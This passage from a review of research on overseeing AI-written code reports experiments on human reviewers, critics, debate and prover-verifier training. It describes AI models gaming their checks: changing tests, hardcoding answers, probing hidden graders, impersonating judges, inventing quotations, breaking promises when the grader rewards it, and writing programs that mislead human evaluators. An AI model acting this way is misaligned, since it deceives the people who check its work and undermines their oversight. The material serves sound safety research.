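The labels in this experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 reviewers used it. Some treated it as a list of requirements and looked back and forth to see whether the code met them. The prompt can replace some of the context a human author would have supplied. It wouldn't reveal the flaw in the booking page, though, because the clinic owner wrote nothing in the prompt about who may open an appointment.

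### Whether people keep the skill to check

Catalini and colleagues worry that automation will remove the work through which people learn to check things. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of this worry in a randomised experiment from Anthropic. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write full solutions to both tasks if asked.

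Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. It covered finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas, which Anthropic considers the most important skills for overseeing AI-written code. The group that had been given the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group. They had finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

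The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the extra practice that people without the assistant got. The median participant in that group encountered three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, compared with one in the assistant group. Some of those errors forced people to learn how Trio works.

Results also varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant group into six patterns:

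| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or confirm their code | 4 | 24% |

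Participants who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and were fairly quick. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores. The lowest scores came from people who relied on the assistant to do their checking.

These groups are tiny. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, a problem that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, points out. People who were already struggling may have been the ones who kept asking the assistant to fix their code, so the table doesn't show that switching to a better pattern would raise someone's score. But the review reports similar splits in other experiments, where people who asked for explanations or hints tended to do better later than people who asked for finished answers.

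An experiment with programming students points in the same direction as the average result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could recall no line at all, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling a line of code is very different from being able to judge it, but the AI group also scored lower on the retention quiz as a whole.

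By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that AI helped students learn. A study session raised their test scores by about one standard deviation without AI, and by roughly a quarter more with it. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but they still had an advantage when the researchers excluded known rule-breakers. The students were in a session meant for study, whereas Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish the tasks as fast as they could. That may explain some of the difference in results, since people in a hurry have less reason to ask for explanations.

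The evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested heavier reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to two elite programming competitions. The researchers think those competitions select for people who use AI to support their practice rather than to avoid it. Slow improvement could also lead people to use AI more.

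The practical worry about the verification gap is that professionals could lose programming skill, which the clinic owner never had. An engineer who learns a new library by delegating may later have to approve AI-written changes that use it, and be less able to see what is wrong with them.

### Outside the laboratory

All of these experiments were short. Khojah and colleagues gave reviewers up to ten minutes per file, and Tang and colleagues allowed 20 minutes per task. Someone who approves AI-written changes every day for a year may get tired or stop expecting problems, or may learn where a particular tool tends to go wrong. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for field studies of fatigue and of how well reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy, especially among less experienced reviewers.

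The code was also unfamiliar to the participants and usually simpler than real code. Khojah and colleagues removed each file's connections to other files so that it could stand alone. Reviewers therefore didn't have to understand a larger system, but this also ruled out flaws that appear only when two parts of a program interact. Reviewers at work know the system better but have more of it to keep in mind, so it's hard to say whether they would be better or worse at detecting flaws.

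Nothing bad happened to participants who missed a flaw. People might check more carefully when their own customers are at risk, although a bonus worth 75% of the basic pay didn't make Virk and Liu's participants reliable. Deadlines at work may make people less careful.

Several of the experiments also included no flawless work, so a participant who called everything faulty would have been right every time. These designs can measure how often people accept faulty work, but they provide little evidence about how often people would reject good work or whether they can tell good work from bad.

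Finally, the experiments used older AI models, which write worse code than current ones. With a better model, software could improve even if reviewers caught a smaller share of the flaws. Suppose 40% of an assistant's changes are flawed and a reviewer misses half of those. Then 20% of all changes are flawed and get accepted. If a newer model gets only 4% of changes wrong, but its flaws are subtler and the reviewer misses 80% of them, that figure falls to about 3%. The old experiments can't tell us how often a current model's changes are flawed or how often reviewers miss those flaws. They also don't cover coding agents that change many files at once. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because an agent leaves its user with even less to do.

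## Experiments on training AI towards human approval

In the experiments above, the AI stayed the same while people judged its work. During training, people's judgements also change the AI. It is not penalised for flaws that raters miss, as with the two booking pages that differed only in a hidden check, so training may make such flaws more common.

The effect of training towards human approval depends on what replaces the errors that people catch. Suppose that of every 100 programs an assistant writes, 35 are correct, 45 are visibly wrong and 20 are subtly wrong. Raters approve the correct programs and the subtly wrong ones. Training then removes all the visibly wrong programs. The table shows three possible outcomes.

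| What replaces the visibly wrong programs | Approved | Correct | Share of approved programs that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet (before training) | 55% | 35% | 36% |
| Correct programs | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| The same mix that raters already approved | 100% | 64% | 36% |
| Subtly wrong programs | 100% | 35% | 65% |

The raters would see the same perfect approval rate in all three cases. The third case is most likely when it is much easier to look right than to be right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out the conditions under which preference data similarly lead a model to agree uncritically with users.

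### Rewarding programs that pass two easy tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in a small coding model, using difficult programming problems. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they studied how evaluators checked programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

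Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on inputs of their choice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

After the training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, but the share of correct programs barely rose. Their verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 47.9% of the programs, up from 29.6%. This result is closest to the last of the three trained outcomes in the table, though much milder.

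The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. Nine of the ten made more errors after the model's training, but with so few people the average increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

Training changed the programs in ways that defeated the students' usual checks. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a student wrote. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The student's first test showed that the original model's program was wrong, but the student accepted the trained model's program.

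The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The wrong programs contained fewer of the mistakes students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activations. A similar method had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

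This half of the study used no human judgements in training. The two easy tests predicted the students' verdicts about as well as one student's verdicts predicted another's, but the experiment directly shows only what happens when developers reward a model for passing weak tests. In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only if it passed every test. Correctness rose, and false acceptance increased much less. This suggests that the weak tests, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

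### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally intended to build on this work. When they reran part of it, they noticed that the trained model answered almost every question with the same letter, A or B, and investigated why. Their critique, first posted on a forum in December 2025, is mostly about the other half of the study, in which a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. With a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, evaluators' false acceptance rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%.

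Chandna and colleagues found two serious problems. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. The model in training was given only the opening of the story, usually about a tenth of the text. When the researchers used GPT-4o to check whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions, the answer was no for 86–88% of them. Training could still make the model more persuasive under these conditions, but it could hardly teach the model to answer correctly.

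They corrected the Chatbot Arena version and ran it again. They gave both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Training with this kind of reward then raised accuracy from 49%, about what guessing would achieve, to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%.

In another run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but left out the information again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking was gone even without the information. This doesn't fit their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The newer model or the new prompts must also have helped remove it.

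Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat the human evaluations for either task. They inspected the programming experiment's code and data, and confirmed that the starting model solved about 35% of the problems, as in the original paper. The training software had cut off the descriptions of roughly a third of the problems and limited each program to 384 tokens, or a few dozen lines. They suggest that this limit could have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. That result has been criticised as unrealistic, but nobody has refuted or reproduced it.

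The comparison run is some evidence that the length limits weren't the main cause, because its programs misled the students much less even though it presumably had the same limits. But a model given only part of the problem is more likely to pass two easy tests than all 34, so the cut-off descriptions may have made the weak reward easier to exploit. The effect could well be smaller with complete descriptions.

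The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long text, and that judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the full text either. They also said that shortening inputs is common when computing power is limited, and that they had neither told the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues point out that the earlier judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentions these design choices.

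The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Real raters often lack information, but a developer who wanted correct answers would at least let the model being trained read the story.

Chandna and colleagues agree that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. But they doubt that the study shows how strong the effect is when developers train on the judgements of hired raters, as in standard RLHF. Feedback from users is the more relevant case for the clinic owner.

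### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Developers also train coding models to pass automated tests, which have their own blind spots. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the ways coding agents exploit them. An agent may change the tests or the expected outputs, write code that works only for the inputs in the tests it can see, or work out how the hidden tests or grading software operate and tailor its patch to them. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, an agent that changes which tests run may be avoiding a failure or making a legitimate adjustment for a different computer system.

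*SpecBench* (2026) tests agents on 30 larger jobs, from reading a common data format to writing an operating-system kernel. The agents can see tests that each cover one feature. Some agents stored the tests' answers in a lookup table instead of writing the software. Others built features that worked separately but didn't share information. On the clinic's page, for instance, the cancellation and reminder features could each pass their own tests while patients still got reminders for appointments they had cancelled.

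In the experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), an agent has to write a function that passes a set of tests, and is instructed not to change the tests. Some of them require different outputs for the same input, so the agent can pass them all only by cheating. For example, it could write a function that counts how often the tests have called it and returns a different answer the second time. Cheating is therefore easy to identify, but agents may well cheat more on impossible tests than in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

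Recent models still cheat. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, summarise several reports from the companies and outside evaluators:

- METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a hidden set of tests.
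- Versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from partway through training, looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of runs on some evaluations.
- A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

These figures measure different things, and an agent can be aware of a grader without cheating. None of them measures how often an agent will rig the tests on an ordinary user's project. An engineer reviewing a pull request can at least check whether the agent changed any tests and run some that it never saw, but the clinic owner would see only that the tests had passed.

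### Siding with the grader

A model that has learned to cheat on tests may have learned one narrow trick, or it may have a general tendency to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues tried to measure the general tendency. This is difficult because a model that acts to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that acts to satisfy the user whenever the grader and the user prefer the same thing.

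Their method changes what a model believes about the grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that favoured one style of code and users who favoured another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The researchers didn't put these preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and choose the answer it thought the evaluators wanted.

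They first tried the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users sometimes appeared to favour the grader.

They then applied it to four versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more. Their responses to conflicts between users, developers and the law changed much less, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The trend was weaker and less consistent on programming exercises in an agent setting closer to what users do.

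Code style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
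| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that training had improved it.

Training a model to cheat on tests also made it side with the grader more on matters unrelated to cheating. Højmark and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that had learned to cheat, and measured how much the grader's supposed preference shifted their choice between two ways of building a list. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the cheating one. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were smaller, at 2 and 15 points.

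These results support part of the worry about approval, because they suggest that models can learn to pursue approval itself. But the graders in the documents were automated, and the o3 versions had none of the safety training that a released model would get. The experiments also don't show that models exploit the mistakes people make when they review code.

### Training models to write work that others can check

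Developers can try to change what training rewards. One option is to train models to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this reduces reward hacking when AI feedback replaces human feedback. Another option is to reward a model for work that a weaker checker can judge correctly.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this on school mathematics problems. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

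Training alternates between the two models. First, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then the prover is rewarded for solutions that convince the verifier, which must be correct when it plays the "helpful" role and incorrect when it plays the "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same tricks are less likely to work again.

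This needs both roles. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%. This is quite direct evidence for the worry about training towards approval, although the approver was a small model rather than a person. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes generally made it harder to fool.

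Rewarding only correct answers had a different drawback. The prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. When human evaluators had 45 seconds to judge each solution, they made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less heavily trained ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Even a perfect set of tests might therefore lead a coding agent to write correct programs that people can't follow. (Wen and colleagues didn't see this problem when they rewarded programs for passing every test, but their task and their training were different.)

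In the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover's solutions were correct more often than the original model's, and evaluators judged both with about the same accuracy. So learning to satisfy a small model also made the work easier for people to check. The sneaky prover's mistakes seemed to become harder for people to spot as training went on, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

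The prover-verifier game improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model reached about 60% accuracy instead of 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". The size of the verifier also mattered. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

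Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution, without changing the answer, so that a small verifier can check it. If the solver is wrong, the rewritten solution should make the mistake easier to catch. In their experiment, also on school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A model trained with the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time, perhaps partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee thought the translations became shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more accurately.

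Both experiments used problems with known answers, which are harder to get for software. To train a coding agent this way, a company could start from small websites with planted holes, as suggested earlier for training a tester. The sneaky prover would earn rewards for pages with holes that the verifier didn't notice, including missing permission checks, so the verifier would practice noticing omissions. The helpful prover might learn to put all permission checks in one place, where the verifier could easily find them. Kirchner and colleagues hoped to extend their method to code, but their results don't show whether it would work there.

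The clinic owner still couldn't read the resulting page, but could run the small verifier on it. Zhang and colleagues note that prover-verifier games have mainly been used to train models, so the games would help the owner only if the company that made the agent had trained it with them.

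## Experiments with AI critics and debaters that assist a weaker judge

An AI critic could help the clinic owner by pointing out flaws in the booking page, or mislead the owner by reporting flaws that don't exist. To measure how often each happens, researchers need a question the judge can't answer alone, and a known correct answer to compare with the judge's verdict.

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a design that has both, known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. For example, twenty clinic owners could each have an agent build a booking page and use an agreed method to try to make it secure. Professional testers would then look for security holes. If they found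 many, the method would have failed, but no patient would have been harmed.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. Their participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it. People who used the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. They must have corrected some of its mistakes instead of just copying its answers.

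The results come from four people per task and 100 questions. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who had beaten the assistant unaided, because the design needs participants who know less than the model. The questions were also multiple choice, so participants always had the right answer among their options, while the clinic owner has no short list of possible flaws that includes the real one.

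### Critics that help people find flaws

The simplest helper in recursive reward modelling is a critic, a model that looks for flaws in another model's work and reports them to a judge. Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although their own summaries were harder to criticise. The researchers found signs that even large models can detect flaws that they don't describe in their critiques.

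OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on these rankings with RLHF.

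One of the programs was ChatGPT's answer to the folder task that Perry and colleagues used, in which code must refuse any file outside "/safedir". The program dealt with the ".." trick but checked only how the path began, so a file in "/safedir-old" would have passed. CriticGPT wrote that an attacker could exploit folders with similar names.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the relevant library. On mistakes ChatGPT made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

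The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. A longer list of complaints was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Suppose 20 of 100 web pages have a serious flaw, and a critic reports a flaw on 16 of those and on 24 of the 80 sound ones. It catches 80% of the flawed pages (its recall), but only 40% of the pages it flags are flawed (its precision). Longer lists raised recall and lowered precision.

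When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and less often added their own. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that did not exist. They also wrote more thorough reviews than people working without help. So the contractors mostly helped by removing false alarms, which requires an ability to recognise them that the clinic owner would not get from reading the comments.

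In another test, contractors rechecked answers from ChatGPT's training data that someone had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and contractors saw its critique, they judged the answer substantially worse than its rating in 24% of cases. Contractors without critiques did so in only 6% of cases. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed critiques describing problems that didn't exist.

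The programs in these tests were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines or files. They also did not test whether a coding model improves when its raters have help from an AI critic.

People have also judged debates, mostly about stories they hadn't read. According to the review of earlier work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, short debates between people didn't significantly improve human judges' accuracy. Later debates did help when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. The owner can't read the code, so they are like a judge who hasn't read the story. But that judge would understand a line quoted from the story, whereas the owner wouldn't understand a quoted line of code.

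### A critic for a weaker AI judge

The judges in the experiments so far were all people, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used only AI models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model wrote a solution, a copy of that model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree with the solution. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, for which hidden tests determined the right verdict, and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

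The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its own solution and the judge hears no other arguments. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines precision P and recall R into 2PR/(P + R) for each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", and averages the two results. This penalises judges who approve too readily. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 43%.

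Debate beat consultancy in three of the five debater-judge pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The table also shows the share of all solutions that the judge wrongly accepted, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking themselves.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Wrongly accepted, consultancy → debate | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
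| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

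Where debate helped, most of the gain came from fewer false acceptances, the error that matters most for training and for the clinic owner.

The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen debaters, a full debate cost about six cents per problem and a single critique about two, not counting the cost of writing the solution. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference with the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

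The gain was smaller when the judge did better without a critic. With a simpler prompt, the judge in the first row got better at judging consultancy, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. When the judge was a model as strong as the debaters, the gain was only 3.3 points with the original prompt. With the simpler prompt, it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Debate mostly made up for the judge's weakness, so a developer with a better judge would need it less.

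### When the judge repeats instead of checking

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if two conditions are met. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claim instead of summarising it as testimony.

The judge did this well on one problem from the first pairing. The program had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have a given total, found by adding up the sizes of all its branches. It accepted any total from n upwards, but the minimum is 2n − 1. With three nodes, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program wrongly accepted 4. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, added an easy case and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge built a new test and found the failure.

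A problem from the gpt-oss pairing went differently. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero, and the critic named that input. The judge replied with a table that wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1, and it reported 99% confidence in its verdict.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues also tested only five pairings. They used an AI model to label what judges checked in the transcripts, and they haven't yet had people verify those labels.

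Debate also depends on an agreed description of what the program should do. In earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako on the BigCodeBench benchmark, debate raised the judge's false acceptance rate to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the solution. The researchers attribute this to faulty tasks. In one task, the description included both ends of a range of dates, but the correct answer under the test was one day shorter. The judge accepted programs that followed the description, and these acceptances were counted as errors because the programs failed the test. An AI-assisted review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

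### Could the clinic owner check the critic's claims?

The owner would easily meet the first condition, because almost any competent critic is better at recognising insecure pages than someone who approves whatever works. Meeting the second depends on how the critic words its claim. The owner can test the claim if the critic gives an address to type, as in the earlier examples, but not if it says only that the server "fetches records without an ownership check".

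Even this can mislead an owner who is logged in as the administrator. Administrators should be able to see every appointment, so a secure page would seem to leak. The critic would need to provide log-ins for two made-up patients and explain what each should see.

Owners are also protected against invented flaws when they can test a critic's claim by running the software. In the programming tasks, critics rejected 4% to 16% of correct solutions, compared with 1% to 3% in the logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think the difference arises because a false account of what code does can look convincing to a judge that isn't running it. An owner who ran the code to test the claim would see that the flaw didn't appear.

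When a critic approves a program, the owner has nothing to try. In all five pairings, critics approved wrong solutions more often than they objected to correct ones, so the owner should trust an approval less than an objection they have confirmed.

### Training a model through debate

Elasky and colleagues used debate only to judge finished work, but in the experiment behind *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind used it to train a model. This model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

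Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by adding comments that impersonated it. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability is probably more useful than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

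Debate led to its own form of reward hacking. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle flaw. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it received more reward for objecting.

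When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. In this setting, letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable. Rebuttals may therefore help more against a critic that has learned to bluff than in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which involved no training.

This method needed more steps to reach peak accuracy than training without a critic, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and used only half of each batch to improve the solutions. All the problems were mathematical, and the researchers measured only whether the final answer was right, whereas a booking page has no final answer to look up. Similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), on easier mathematics, also raised accuracy, but their critic learned to mislead the judge and reward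 hacking got worse.

### Do AI reviewers share the writer's blind spots?

A critic is useful only if it notices what the writer missed. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues test this on a fairly large scale, because the critic was always a copy of the model that wrote the solution. Going by their figures, the critics endorsed between 27% and 53% of the wrong programs, and between 22% and 51% of the wrong answers to the logic puzzles. So the models recognised many of their own mistakes, as in *Broken by Default*, but not reliably. Elasky and colleagues didn't try other companies' models as critics, so their experiments can't rule out that some of the mistakes the critics missed were hard for any reviewer to see.

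In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) compared AI reviewers from different companies on a very small scale. In a first experiment, Claude reviewed five short functions with textbook bugs, such as a leap-year mistake, and found every bug in every run. The reviewers did worse when the code broke a rule from a specialised field. The table shows how many times out of five each reviewer found such a bug when it had no specification to consult.

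| Subject of the broken rule | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the "gas day" starts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 found the same three bugs, so using both would have caught no more than using one. Adding Gemini to either would have caught a fourth. Amazon Q, which ran on an older Claude model, found no bugs that the newer one missed. In the fuel example, the code had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude's output gave the swapped values as the official rule in all five runs.

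The experiment used five planted bugs, so its counts are weak evidence of how often reviewers overlap in general. Because the bugs were not mistakes an AI had made while writing the code, the experiment shows what reviewers don't know but not whether they repeat the writer's errors. Zietsman's automated tests caught every bug, but their author knew where the bugs were.

Zietsman summarises larger studies with similar results. In one, by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), several models often agreed on the same plausible but wrong program, so a vote discarded the correct one. Selecting programs for their diversity, rather than by vote, recovered up to 95% of the benefit that fully independent models would have given. In another study, the errors of AI-written checks were tightly clustered, while human errors varied widely.

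The clinic's missing check is closer to a textbook bug, so reviewers from any of these companies might well find it. The rule that the accountant may see bills but not the reasons for visits is more like the diagnosis codes, except that no model could have read it anywhere, so more reviewers wouldn't help unless the owner wrote it down.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Agents can also miss a flaw because each treats it as another agent's responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same software task either to a single Claude agent or to a team of nine, with one manager and eight coders. The main task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient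 on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between catching cases and limiting spending. The researchers scored the programs automatically on records with known outcomes.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower. With Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 it was about 35 points lower, and with two less capable models the gap was five points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points.

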